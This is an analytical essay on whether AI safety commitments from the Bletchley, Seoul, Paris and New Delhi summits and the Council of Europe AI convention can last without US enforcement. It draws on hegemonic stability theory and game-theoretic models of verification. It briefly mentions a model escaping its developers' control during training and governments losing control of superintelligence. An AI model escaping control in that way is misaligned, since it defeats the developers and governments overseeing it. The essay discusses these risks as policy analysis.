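# Whether International AI Safety Commitments Can Be Sustained Without a Dominant State's Enforcement Power

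## What has been promised on AI safety, and what happens when a promise is broken

International commitments on AI safety are promises that governments and companies make about how they will develop and use artificial intelligence. Most date from November 2023 or later, when the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed, each with its own declaration. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union, drew up a treaty, and the United Nations set up a scientific panel and a yearly meeting of governments. None of these texts includes a penalty for a breach or gives any court, agency or state the job of enforcement. Whether the promises can last therefore depends a good deal on whether a powerful state chooses to enforce them. In practice that state would be the United States,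 home to most of the leading AI companies.

A *commitment* is a stated promise by a state or a company about how it will develop or use AI, whether or not it is legally binding. Commitments belong to a *regime*, the rules, institutions and shared expectations that govern one area of international affairs, such as nuclear weapons or trade. *Compliance* is behaviour that matches a commitment, whatever the reason for it. A government that promises to test powerful models, and would have tested them anyway, complies without any enforcement. *Enforcement* means making a breach do the offender more harm than good, by punishing the offender, withdrawing benefits or physically preventing the act. It usually depends on *verification*, which means gathering evidence, by inspection or technical means, on whether the parties are complying. Finding a breach does not by itself punish or prevent it. A *dominant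 state*, which political scientists call a hegemon, is strong enough in one area to make and enforce the rules largely alone.

### What governments have signed

| Commitment | Parties | Legal force | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 29 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Not binding | Nobody | Nothing specified |
| Seoul Declaration and Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (Declaration); 27 countries and the EU (Statement); China in neither | Not binding | Nobody | Nothing specified |
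| Council of Europe convention on AI, September 2024 | 21 signatories, including the US; only the EU has ratified | Binding on parties once in force; not in force as of October 2026 | Each party's own oversight body, with reports to the other parties | Negotiation |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 signatories, including China; not the US or the UK | Not binding | Nobody | Nothing specified |
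| UN scientific panel on AI, August 2025 | Serves all UN members | No duties on states about AI | The panel assesses evidence on AI, not the conduct of states | Nothing specified |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, August 2025 | Open to all UN members | No duties on states about AI | Nobody | Nothing specified |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 91 countries and organisations, including the US and China | Not binding | Nobody | Nothing specified |

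It is hard to say what would count as a breach of the summit declarations. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the signatories accept that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, has the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They undertake to cooperate more, build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and develop their own risk-based policies, while recognising that their approaches may differ. They also "encourage" developers to be open about how they plan to measure and limit dangerous capabilities. A government that let a company release an untested model the following week would have ignored the spirit of the declaration without clearly breaking any of its terms.

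Governments have still delivered some of the shared science on the Bletchley Declaration's agenda, with no one forcing them. By early 2025, the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had set up AI safety institutes or similar bodies, and the British institute had published an *International AI Safety Report* with contributions from 33 countries (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, 2025). But these steps required little sacrifice and the governments involved mostly wanted to take them, so they are weak evidence about whether a promise to hold back a valuable model would survive.

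The Seoul texts went a little further on paper, since ministers agreed to work on thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe. Leading companies also made voluntary pledges at the same summit. Shortly before the Paris meeting, *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025), a critique of such agreements, described it as an "action summit" that would start to advance more binding requirements. The meeting ended with another non-binding statement, on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign.

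By the New Delhi summit, the focus had moved away from safety. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), in the copy posted by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, deals mainly with access to AI, skills, energy efficiency and economic growth. It has a short passage on secure and trusted AI but does not use the word "safety". The signatories "take note of" various charters, platforms and guiding principles, most of them labelled voluntary. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 endorsements, including those of the US and China, and a day later IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported 91. Between 2023 and 2026, the number of endorsers roughly tripled, with Russia and Iran now among them, while the part about catastrophic risk disappeared. The two changes are probably connected,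 since a text that requires little is easy to endorse, though the Indian hosts also had their own priorities.

### The one treaty

The exception to this voluntary language is a framework convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. It does not yet bind anyone as a party. To enter into force, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. In October 2026 the Dutch government's register entry for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the US, the UK, Canada and Japan, and one ratification, by the European Union. The Council of Europe (2026) dates that ratification to 15 May. The EU is not a member state of the Council, so all three required member-state ratifications were still missing.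 The treaty takes effect on the first of the month after a three-month waiting period, so even four more ratifications that October would have brought it into force only in February 2027.

The Hungarian business site Portfolio, in *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), summarises an analysis by the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it is a treaty in form but for now mostly a signal. Signatories gain a reputational benefit at once and, until they ratify, have only a limited duty under general treaty law not to defeat the convention's object and purpose.

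If the treaty receives the missing ratifications, each party would have to designate an independent national body to oversee its own compliance. Each party would also have to report to the Conference of the Parties, a meeting of the governments that have joined, within two years and periodically after that. The Conference could discuss problems and make recommendations. Two parties in dispute would negotiate or use any other peaceful means they both chose. Any party could leave on little more than three months' notice. ICT4Peace's *The first international treaty on AI governance* points out that the Conference has no fixed schedule of meetings, and finds little in the text to encourage compliance beyond the duty to report. When governments agreed the text, Australia's Lowy Institute wrote that it has "no proper enforcement regime".

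One clause resembles a sanction. The Conference may restrict the participation of a party that has ceased to be a member of the Council of Europe after a serious violation of the Council's founding principles. But a state could break every article of the AI convention without triggering this clause. Individuals get a firmer remedy, because each party must give people whose human rights an AI system has violated a way to complain to a competent authority. That remedy works only where the national government complies with the treaty.

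The convention's scope is also narrow. It excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. Each government declares how it will address the risks from private companies. The EU has declared that it will do so through its AI Act, Norway that it will apply the treaty's principles directly, and Ukraine that it will take "other appropriate measures". Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects what he calls the exemption of most private-sector activity to limit the convention's effectiveness. "Exemption" is slightly too strong, because governments must address the risks from private actors, though they have wide latitude over how. The bigger gap for frontier safety may be that the convention does not apply to research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing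 itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A model that escapes its developers' control during training could therefore do harm before most of the treaty applied to it.

This is normal for a framework convention, a treaty that sets out principles first and leaves the harder obligations for later. The preamble expressly allows for further instruments, but the governments haven't yet finished the first step.

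The two UN bodies that the General Assembly created in August 2025 are even further from enforcement. The experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI summarise the evidence, and governments and others discuss it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, argues that the UN generally cannot override the will of sovereign states on technology, and that its practice of working by consensus weakens texts towards what the most reluctant states will accept. It also argues that enforcement becomes impossible when the parties continually dispute what counts as compliance. The panel could help indirectly here, because a scientific body that most governments trust is one of the few things that might narrow such disputes.

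### Why AI is hard to make agreements about

An arms-control treaty usually covers weapons that the signatory governments themselves own. But a few private firms build frontier AI, so a government that signs a safety commitment has to turn it into rules for companies that know far more about the technology than it does. Chatham House notes that the £100 million the UK committed to its AI safety institute over two years is less than major labs spend in a week. Limited access is a more serious problem than this funding gap, since an inspector doesn't need as much money as the firm it inspects. According to Chatham House, regulators mostly rely on what developers report or voluntarily show them, and lack the authority to compel wholesale disclosure of training data, model designs or safety tests.

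AI's uses are also mostly civilian. Governments can agree to ban a nerve agent because hardly anyone needs one, whereas the same AI model may help a hospital, a software company and someone planning a cyberattack. No government wants to give the technology up, and the New Delhi signatories made wider access to it a goal in its own right. This leaves fewer ways to punish a breach. Denying a country AI systems or the hardware to run them may be the most obvious penalty, but it also withholds what many states joined the talks to get.

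A trained model is a large file of numbers. Making the file can take a huge data centre and months of work, but copying it takes very little, and nobody can count the copies the way inspectors count missiles. Once a dangerous model has leaked or its developer has published it, punishment may deter the next developer but won't undo the release. An agreement on AI therefore depends heavily on what happens during training, before a model is released.

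Analysts disagree about whether outsiders can observe AI training. McBride and Thierer argue that monitoring worked for nuclear weapons because the components were scarce, expensive or bulky and the goal was clear. For AI, they say, monitors would need deep access to models, data and proprietary code, which competing firms and states are very unlikely to grant, and the high cost of training, which now limits the number of developers, is changing rapidly. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review focus on hardware instead. Most would regulate any model whose training uses more than a set amount of computing power, or *compute*, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. Compute comes from physical chips with a concentrated supply chain, so in principle outsiders can detect it, measure it and deny developers access to it.

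Both sides are partly right. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, which supports McBride and Thierer. But the cost of staying at the frontier has been rising, and Chatham House cites a projection by OpenAI's chief executive that a future training run could require $100 billion of capital. Monitoring a promise about the most advanced models might therefore involve watching only a few firms for some time yet, whereas monitoring a promise that no one will build a model above some fixed level of danger means watching more parties every year. Measuring compute alone also won't show what a model can do, so monitoring would still require some of the access that McBride and Thierer think is unobtainable.

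The pace of AI development makes these problems worse. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10^26, and proposals for international agreements mostly start lower, some as low as 10^21. Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who would revise such thresholds as often as "every couple of months". The Council of Europe convention took twenty months from its opening to its first ratification, and an amendment to it takes effect only after every party has accepted it. A treaty that wrote a threshold into its text on those terms would almost always be out of date. The alternative is to let a smaller body change the threshold, but governments would have to trust that body with a decision worth a great deal of money to their own companies.

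### Four questions for any way of enforcing a promise

States and companies can penalize a broken promise in several ways, including retaliation, trade bans, blacklists, control over chips, and laws that shut a firm out of a market. How well any of these would suit AI depends on the answers to four questions.

Under the convention, the job of detecting a breach would fall first to an oversight body set up by the state that made the promise. Even an honest and well-equipped inspector would struggle to assess the most advanced AI systems. Scholefield and colleagues describe evaluations, the tests that developers and institutes run for dangerous capabilities, as an immature science. The UK institute has said that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

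A finding that a commitment has been broken carries no penalty until a party able to impose one decides to do so. Most international institutions lack that ability, which leaves states, acting alone or in groups, and private parties such as banks and customers, who can refuse to deal with an offender.

A country that punishes a foreign AI supplier by cutting it off also loses the supplier's product. Chatham House observes that many developing countries depend on the US or China for AI technology, and that worry about access has made middle-sized powers less keen on strict rules. Each would prefer that another country did the punishing. A party that benefits from a rule or its enforcement without sharing the burden is a *free rider*, and if all of a rule's supporters are free riders, nobody enforces it.

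The United States stayed out of the Paris statement, has not ratified the convention it signed in 2024, and has withdrawn from climate accords and the World Health Organization, though it endorsed the New Delhi text. If it stopped taking part, the effect would depend on what the mechanism relies on it to provide. If US agencies supply the evidence, or US companies the technology that others threaten to withhold, finding a substitute might take years. If the penalty is exclusion from some other large market, the remaining members could still impose it, but they would have to decide whether to impose it on American firms and perhaps face American retaliation.

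## Why a dominant state is thought necessary, and the case that it is not

A government that punishes another for breaking a promise bears a cost, while most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose a government lets a company release a kind of AI model that it had promised to keep off the market, and another government responds with trade sanctions. If the sanctions work, every country is safer, including those that did nothing, but the country that imposed them has lost exports. Economists call a benefit like this a *public good* because no one can be excluded from it and one party's enjoyment leaves no less for the rest. Governments are therefore tempted to free-ride on enforcement, even when they would all gain by sharing the cost.

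In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economic historian Charles Kindleberger blamed the depth of the 1930s slump partly on the lack of a country willing to keep its markets open and lend to others in the crisis. Britain no longer had the means to do this, and the United States held back although it did. The political scientist Robert Keohane, in *The Demand for International Regimes* (1982), quotes Kindleberger's conclusion that a stable world economy needs "a stabilizer, one stabilizer".

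The same reasoning applies to other kinds of rules. A very large country may gain more from a working system than it would spend maintaining the whole system alone. It then maintains the system whether or not others contribute, so free riders are not much of a threat. Political scientists call this *hegemonic stability theory*. Robert Gilpin, in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), applied the theory to a longer span of history. In his account, the victor of a great war writes the rules to suit itself, provides security and other things that smaller states value, and eventually finds that leading takes more resources than it brings in. Stephen Krasner (1976), in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, concluded that open trade is most likely when one state has a commanding share of economic power, although only about half of the six historical periods he examined fit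 the claim.

A dominant state can find enforcement worthwhile for reasons that have little to do with the rules it enforces. Krasner (1990), in *Declining American Leadership in the World Economy*, argues that the United States supported an open economic order after 1945 mainly to contain communism, and that it built up the economies of Western Europe and Japan because it wanted strong and reliable allies. A state with such motives can also lose interest in enforcement for reasons unrelated to the rules.

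### What happens to the sums when the leader leaves

Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, distinguishes a benevolent version of the theory from a coercive one. A benevolent leader supplies the rules itself and lets other states benefit without contributing, while a coercive leader makes them contribute and obey. He argues that both versions assume that the rules are public goods and that states cannot act collectively to supply them. He thinks the second assumption is likely to fail, so the theory may be wrong even where the rules are public goods.

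In a hypothetical example, enforcing a rule costs 4 units a year, and the leading state gains 5 from it. The leader pays the full cost, for a net gain of 1, and would do so even if no other state contributed. Three middle-sized states gain 1.5 each, so none would pay the full cost alone, and none has to while the leader pays. If the leader stops paying, the three states' combined gain of 4.5 still exceeds the cost. If they split it equally, each pays about 1.33 and has a net gain of about 0.17.

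It is less clear whether they would do so. With three states, each knows that its own refusal would end enforcement, because the other two gain only 3 between them. Refusing saves a state 1.33 but loses it 1.5, so once two have committed, the third does better to contribute. But a state that expects the others to refuse should also refuse, and the arithmetic doesn't determine which outcome they reach, so they need a way to commit together. Adding a fourth state with the same stake raises the total gain to 6 and lowers each state's contribution to 1. But any three could then manage without the fourth, so each may hold out in the hope of free riding on the others.

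If the leader stops contributing to enforcement but still benefits from it, its net benefit rises from 1 to 5. A leader that expects others to step in therefore has a reason to stop contributing, and the others have a reason to appear less able to enforce the commitments than they are.

Snidal goes further and claims that a leader's decline can make the result better overall and more fairly distributed. The example can't show this, because the amount of enforcement in it is fixed, while in practice it can vary. A leader acting alone provides only as much as suits its own interests, whereas a group that bargains together has reason to count the gains of all its members and may provide more. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, accepted that cooperation can survive a leader's decline but called Snidal's defence of the point ill-founded,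 and they offered a different model to support it. The possibility therefore has stronger support than Snidal's original proof gave it.

A more damaging problem with the example is its assumption that enforcement works just as well after the leader exits as before. Let *n* be the number of states in the group, *b* the gain to each from fully effective enforcement, *e* the fraction of that effect that remains after the exit, and *c* the cost of enforcement. The group can cover the cost only if *n* × *b* × *e* is greater than *c*. With three states, a gain of 1.5 each and a cost of 4, *e* has to stay above 0.89, so the states would lose money by continuing enforcement if it lost much more than a tenth of its effect.

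| Situation | Gain to each paying state | Paying states | Total gain | Cost | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader pays alone | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Leader leaves, enforcement works as before | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Leader leaves, enforcement loses a fifth of its effect | 1.2 | 3 | 3.6 | 4 | −0.4 |
| Same loss, but a fourth state joins | 1.2 | 4 | 4.8 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Enforcement loses half its effect, four states | 0.75 | 4 | 3 | 4 | −1 |

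For AI, an American exit would probably reduce the effect by far more than a tenth wherever the penalty or the evidence depends on American companies and agencies. American retaliation would also raise the cost *c*, and with *c* above 4.5 the three states would give up even if their penalties worked perfectly.

Small groups of states have some advantages. Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, notes that economic bargaining among the rich countries of his day rarely depended on more than a few governments, which watched one another closely and could respond to each other's moves. He thought a few strong states like these could replace a dominant one, or at least supplement it. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, a study of great-power cooperation, calls such a set of states a "group hegemon", but adds that its members need an institution through which to work together, as well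 as power and global interests. Frontier AI has few developers, based in few countries, which makes monitoring easier. But most of the developers are based in the United States, so a group without it would lack the state best able to monitor them.

Critics of the theory also doubt that international rules are usually public goods. Krasner, who is otherwise sympathetic to the idea that order needs a powerful state, thinks political scientists have exaggerated how common such goods are. Only members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main post-war trade agreement, could claim the benefits of its deals, and a group that can exclude those who don't contribute has less need of a dominant state to sustain it. This objection is weaker for AI safety than for trade. If a penalty deters a company from releasing a model that would help someone make a pathogen, it protects even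 countries that contributed nothing to it, and nobody can exclude them. Shared testing facilities or early access to safety research would be easier to reserve for members, but the most important benefit, preventing a catastrophe, is about as close to a pure public good as any in international politics.

### Why rules may outlive the state that made them

Keohane accepts that the United States played a large part in building the post-war economic regimes, but he argues that a regime is easier to maintain than to create. To create one, governments have to find out what the others want, settle the terms and take the risk that their partners will cheat, all without an institution to help them. Once the regime exists, officials meet regularly, see one another's documents and learn which governments keep their word, which makes new agreements easier to reach. Members would have to rebuild these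 advantages if they let the regime collapse, so they may keep to rules that none of them would choose today.

Repeated dealings across many subjects also make cheating more expensive. Keohane imagines a government under pressure from its makers of nuts and bolts to restrict imports. On that issue alone, breaking the trade rules would pay. But the government also wants other countries to open their markets to its semiconductors, and it expects them to remember. No dominant state has to step in, because the other members can respond on whatever subject hurts. (The conditions under which such retaliation holds an agreement together are the subject of the section on reciprocity.)

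Keohane explains why regimes lag behind shifts in power using a model that the economist Oliver Williamson built for cartels. In the model, a group can be stable with either high or low levels of communication and cooperation. Moving a group from the low level to the high one takes much more favourable circumstances than keeping it there afterwards. On this view, rules could survive a leader's decline even if nobody could build them any longer. The political scientist G. John Ikenberry makes a related argument about the institutions that the United States founded after 1945. Governments have organised themselves around these institutions, and setting up alternatives would be difficult, so even members that dislike the terms often stay. He accepts that America's dominant power helped it create them.

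The evidence from the 1970s and 1980s is somewhat weaker than the title *After Hegemony* suggests. Krasner's figures show that the American share of total output in the OECD, the club of advanced industrial economies, fell from 58 per cent in 1953 to 38 per cent in 1975, but was still about 35 per cent in 1988. The trade and monetary regimes therefore survived with a weaker leader, but they didn't have to survive without one. In Keohane's account, individual members rather than institutions have to do the punishing, and he describes the result as "neither swift nor certain".

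The bigger difficulty for AI is that there is very little of a regime to maintain. Most of the protection that Keohane and Ikenberry describe comes from habits and investment built up over years, which a regime on frontier AI doesn't have. Keohane thinks new regimes usually grow out of old ones, and the summits, safety institutes and UN bodies may provide some information and let some officials get to know each other, but the AI regime is still at the stage where a dominant state helps most.

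Keohane thinks that states can create a regime without a hegemon if they share a strong enough interest, if few of them matter to the outcome, and if they can observe one another's compliance. A sudden crisis can also push them to do so. His example is the International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries formed after the embargo of 1973, though the United States took a leading part in founding it. AI meets the condition about numbers fairly well but does badly on observation, because companies guard the most important facts. Keohane also expected governments with closed decision-making to have more trouble winning their partners' trust, and cooperation to decline as an issue becomes more prominent in domestic politics. Both expectations count against an AI agreement, which has to include China and concerns a technology voters have begun to notice.

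### Whether keeping promises depends on punishment

The argument for a dominant state assumes that governments will cheat if they can get away with it, but a respectable body of opinion holds that they mostly won't. The lawyer Louis Henkin wrote that nearly all nations keep nearly all of their international obligations nearly all of the time, and Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes tried to explain why in *On Compliance* (1993). Governments negotiate treaties that suit them, find it easier to follow a settled rule than to keep reconsidering it, and generally feel bound by what they have signed. When they do fall short, Chayes and Chayes argue, it is usually because the text is ambiguous, the government lacks the money or skill to carry it out, or the necessary changes take time. Sanctions do little about any of these problems. Clearer rules, reporting, technical help and a forum for settling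 disputes would do more good, and none of them requires a dominant state.

In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom accepted that compliance is high but replied that it may be high because governments promise so little. They measured the depth of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A shallow agreement offers little temptation to cheat and needs hardly any enforcement, so compliance with it is no evidence that states would comply with a deep one. The prospect of losing goodwill worth 2 may well stop a government from breaking a rule when it would gain 1, but not when it would gain 10.

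Each side implies a different programme for AI. If Chayes and Chayes are right, money should go towards defining terms such as "severe risk", training evaluators and helping governments that cannot test frontier models themselves. Much of the present weakness of AI commitments does seem to come from unclear terms and a lack of expertise. The signatories to the Seoul statement never settled where a dangerous threshold lies, and a ministry that signed sincerely will still fail to supervise a developer if no one there can read a safety evaluation.

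If Downs, Rocke and Barsoom are right, the good record of the summit declarations is close to worthless as evidence, because those texts are about as shallow as agreements get. A deep commitment would be something like a limit on training new models, or a year's delay before releasing a model that a rival might release first. For commitments of that sort, their argument seems stronger than the view that states break agreements because they lack the capacity to comply. The United States and China have the staff and money to understand any rule they sign, so if either allowed training past an agreed limit, it would most likely be by choice. Incapacity would still explain many breaches elsewhere, but probably not the ones the rest of the world would fear most.

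### How dominant the United States is in AI

Capacity and willingness are separate questions, as the United States showed in the 1930s. The American lead in capacity is large but uneven. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, against 15 from China and three from the whole of Europe. Private investment in AI that year came to about $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China. These figures are crude, because researchers have to decide which models are notable and private investment excludes much of what the Chinese state spends. They are also a poor guide to quality. In a popular ranking in which users vote between anonymous answers, the best American model was 9 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in January 2024 and less than 2 per cent ahead in February 2025, according to the same report. Such gaps change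 with each new release, so any single measurement is limited evidence.

Krasner's figures allow a rough comparison with the early 1950s, when nobody doubted American dominance. The American economy was a little over three times the size of the Soviet Union's in 1951, and about eight times Britain's and seventeen times Japan's in 1953. The AI figures for 2024 are similar. The United States was far ahead of its allies and had one serious rival, which had produced somewhat more than a third as many notable models. American firms still lead the field, and the country controls important parts of the supply of advanced chips, which a later section examines. The United States is much less dominant as a customer, with only about a quarter of world output at market exchange rates. A foreign developer shut out of the American market might lose a great deal of business but could still sell to most of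 the world.

This is probably enough for the United States to enforce most rules on frontier AI, if it wanted to. Over its own companies it needs only a statute and a regulator, not international leverage. But the theory applies oddly to AI, because Kindleberger's stabilizer mostly supplied things to other countries or disciplined them. A dominant state that enforced limits on frontier AI would have to start with its own companies, since most of the firms are there, and it would lose more from the limits than any other country. In the earlier example, the leader's gain of 5 might shrink to 3 after subtracting its own firms' losses, and even a very large state will not pay a bill of 4 to gain 3.

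The United States' willingness to enforce agreements has been weaker than its capacity for some time. In *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible*, Keohane (2016) revisited his argument from three decades earlier that the United States had lost the ability to make and enforce the economic rules and that its "egoism" would make it less ready to invest in leadership. On AI, the United States has kept out of some agreements and endorsed others that require little. Willingness can also change much faster than capacity. An election or a serious accident could alter what Washington wants within months, whereas another country would need years to build a comparable AI industry. An agreement that relies on American enforcement therefore depends on American willingness, which is less predictable than American capacity.

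### Agreements without the United States

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that without the United States most international agreements on AI "would be a farce". Most frontier models are built there, so rules on developing them need its participation, and rules on their use and spread have to contend with its control over chips. He sees little reason for it to join, because if it wanted to change how companies build or deploy AI, it could mostly do so through its own state and federal institutions. It may want manufacturing or help with export controls from other countries, but it can regulate AI without them.

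Leicht doesn't think anyone else can fill the gap. In his view, a Chinese-led agreement would make the United States suspicious of whoever joined it, and no middle-sized power wants to risk its access to American chips and models. He thinks the middle powers know less about AI than the governments they would like to restrain, and have no leverage over them. Washington and Beijing might also see the middle powers' proposals as an attempt to catch up. He says most governments were paying little attention, and cites an American plan, since withdrawn, that sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips. Few countries, he says, bargained seriously over their tier.

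Leicht adds an argument about timing that doesn't depend on the United States. Negotiations take years, and governments keep changing their minds about what AI is for in the meantime. The EU's AI Act began as technical consumer-market regulation. When AI became a political subject, heads of government took over, reopened compromises their officials had reached, and nearly lost the whole law. He expects the same of any treaty drafted ahead of events. He would rather prepare for short, narrow agreements made in a crisis, with modular proposals ready "in the drawer" and better-informed governments in countries such as Switzerland, India and Qatar.

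Leicht is persuasive about limits on frontier training, where an agreement that left out most of the developers would bind few of the relevant companies. His claim is too broad when applied to other kinds of commitment. Governments can regulate what companies sell on their territory, and American firms that want to sell there have to comply even if the United States has signed no agreement. States can also sustain an agreement without the United States when they get most of the benefit from one another. After the United States withdrew from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, in 2017, the remaining eleven countries signed a modified version the next year because each still wanted access to the other ten markets. Middle powers might sustain shared testing or incident reporting on similar terms, though neither would stop an American or Chinese developer from training a dangerous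 model.

There is still a case for building institutions early, even if one prefers to make agreements in a crisis. Governments will negotiate faster in an emergency if their officials already know one another and have agreed on what to measure, and Keohane thinks this is much of the purpose of regimes. A modest agreement among the countries that Leicht wants to prepare might be one of the better ways to prepare them.

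Leicht's model for a reactive agreement is the 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme. It was narrow, the United States drove it, and China and Russia joined. In 2018 the United States withdrew and restored its sanctions. The other parties stayed in, but European governments couldn't persuade their companies to defy the sanctions, and Iran began to exceed the agreed limits in 2019. This supports Leicht's view of how much an agreement can lose when the United States leaves. It also counts against his remedy, since a deal struck in a crisis and built around American power is just as exposed to a change in American policy as a treaty written in advance.

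## Agreements kept by reciprocity, and how fast cheating must be caught

Two rivals can keep an agreement without an enforcer if each expects the other to stop complying once it discovers a breach. Neither has to impose sanctions, because the cheat's only punishment is losing its rival's restraint. In Keohane's trade example, the partners had many other issues on which they could respond to a breach. The United States and China might have to sustain an AI agreement through a single issue, with each holding back from training, or from releasing, some class of model only as long as the other did the same.

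### The arithmetic of cheating

Game theorists model this situation as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each state chooses between restraint and racing. A state that races while the other holds back receives T, the temptation payoff, and the state that holds back does worst. Each receives R if both hold back and P if both race. T is larger than R, which is larger than P. In a single round, racing gives a state a higher payoff whatever the other does, so both race and receive P, although both would have preferred R.

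Repetition gives each side something to lose. Let d be the weight that a state puts on next month's payoff compared with this month's, and let L be the number of months for which a cheat escapes notice. Once the rival finds out, it races too and never goes back. A state that always complies collects a stream of payoffs worth R/(1 − d) today. A cheat collects T for L months and P from then on, which is worth [T × (1 − d^L) + P × d^L]/(1 − d). Restraint is at least as good as cheating when

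d^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

If R = 3, P = 1 and the monthly d is 0.95, a payoff a year away counts for a little over half of the same payoff today, and compliance is worth 60. With T at 5, cheating yields about 57 if it stays hidden for 12 months and about 63 if it stays hidden for 15, so the rival has to catch it within about 13 months. If T is instead 20, because the forbidden model would bring a far larger commercial or military lead, the right-hand side of the formula rises from 0.5 to about 0.89, and the rival has only about two months to catch the cheating.

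| Temptation (T) | Months allowed if d = 0.90 | Months allowed if d = 0.95 | Months allowed if d = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 13 | 68 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 25 |
| 20 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| 50 | less than 1 | less than 1 | 4 |

These payoffs are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the table shows that patience can matter as much as good inspection. With T at 20, the agreement could survive even if inspectors took most of a year to detect cheating, provided governments discount the future by 1 per cent a month rather than 10 per cent. The discount factor d must also include the chance that the agreement collapses for an unrelated reason. A 5 per cent monthly risk of a crisis over Taiwan, or of a new president who withdraws, would lower d to 0.95 even for perfectly patient leaders.

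The punisher also loses by going back to racing. It gets P instead of R, which in the example is a loss of 2 a month, the same as the cheat's. The threat is still believable, because a state whose rival is already racing does better by racing too. A threat to race forever is harder to believe, since both sides would soon want to return to the agreement. A shorter punishment can work if it lasts long enough to cancel what the cheat gained. With T at 5 and a breach that stays hidden for six months, the injured side would have to race for at least nine months.

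This calculation assumes that the cheat falls back to P when its rival finds out. If it instead keeps part of its lead and receives W a month from then on, W replaces P in the formula. When W is 2, the time allowed for detection drops from 13 months to seven if T is 5, and from two months to one if T is 20. If W is greater than R, the cheat is better off after discovery than it was under the agreement, so detection after the breach has succeeded cannot deter it, however fast. An AI model that greatly sped up its owner's AI research might give such a lead, since the owner could widen the gap while the rival was still restarting its programme. Monitors would then have to find the project before it finished, and the rival would need some way to stop it, because resuming its own work would leave it behind.

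### Whether either side wants to build first

The prisoner's dilemma assumes that each state would prefer to race while the others hold back. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that this is not true of artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. The paper starts from the premises of people who want the United States to race, that ASI would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. It argues that these premises make winning the race extremely dangerous.

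A nuclear power would have a reason to attack a project building a system that could overcome its deterrent before the project was complete, perhaps by cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres. If the project survived, the winner would have a system stronger than any army, but developed too quickly to be sure of controlling it. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could use it to take over their own country. On this view, secrecy wouldn't help much, because espionage would let rivals keep pace, and a project secure enough to prevent espionage would give them more reason to attack.

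If governments accept this, they face what Katzke and Futerman call a *trust dilemma*. Each government prefers joint restraint to every other outcome, including racing alone, and races only if it expects the other to. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, one side gets 2 and the other gets 0. The printed table, read in the usual way, gives the 2 to the side that holds back, which would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did. Their argument works only if the 2 goes to the side that races.

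With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one in nine chance that its rival is holding back too. If joint restraint were worth only 3, the chance would need to be at least one in two. Because the required confidence falls as the gap between restraint and racing grows, they claim that verification can be far from perfect. They also suggest that such a treaty might hardly need enforcement, since no party would have a reason to break it.

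The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma rest on different beliefs about risk. Suppose a state that builds alone receives T if all goes well, but the project might end in war, loss of control or a seizure of power. If the state scores that disaster at zero and joint restraint at 3, it prefers restraint only when the chance of disaster is above 40 per cent for T = 5, or 85 per cent for T = 20. Few governments are likely to be that pessimistic. If it scores the disaster at −100, however, a chance of about 2 per cent is enough for T = 5, and about 14 per cent for T = 20. So a government that sees loss of control as a bad accident is in a prisoner's dilemma. If it believes loss of control would mean the end of the country, it may be in a trust dilemma even if it considers that outcome unlikely.

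Beliefs about the rival matter too. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America doesn't. It builds, despite the risk to everyone, because it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control of its own system. A Chinese government that reasoned the same way would also build. Verification is therefore useful in both models, because it makes the threat of retaliation credible in a prisoner's dilemma and reassures a government that would prefer to hold back in a trust dilemma.

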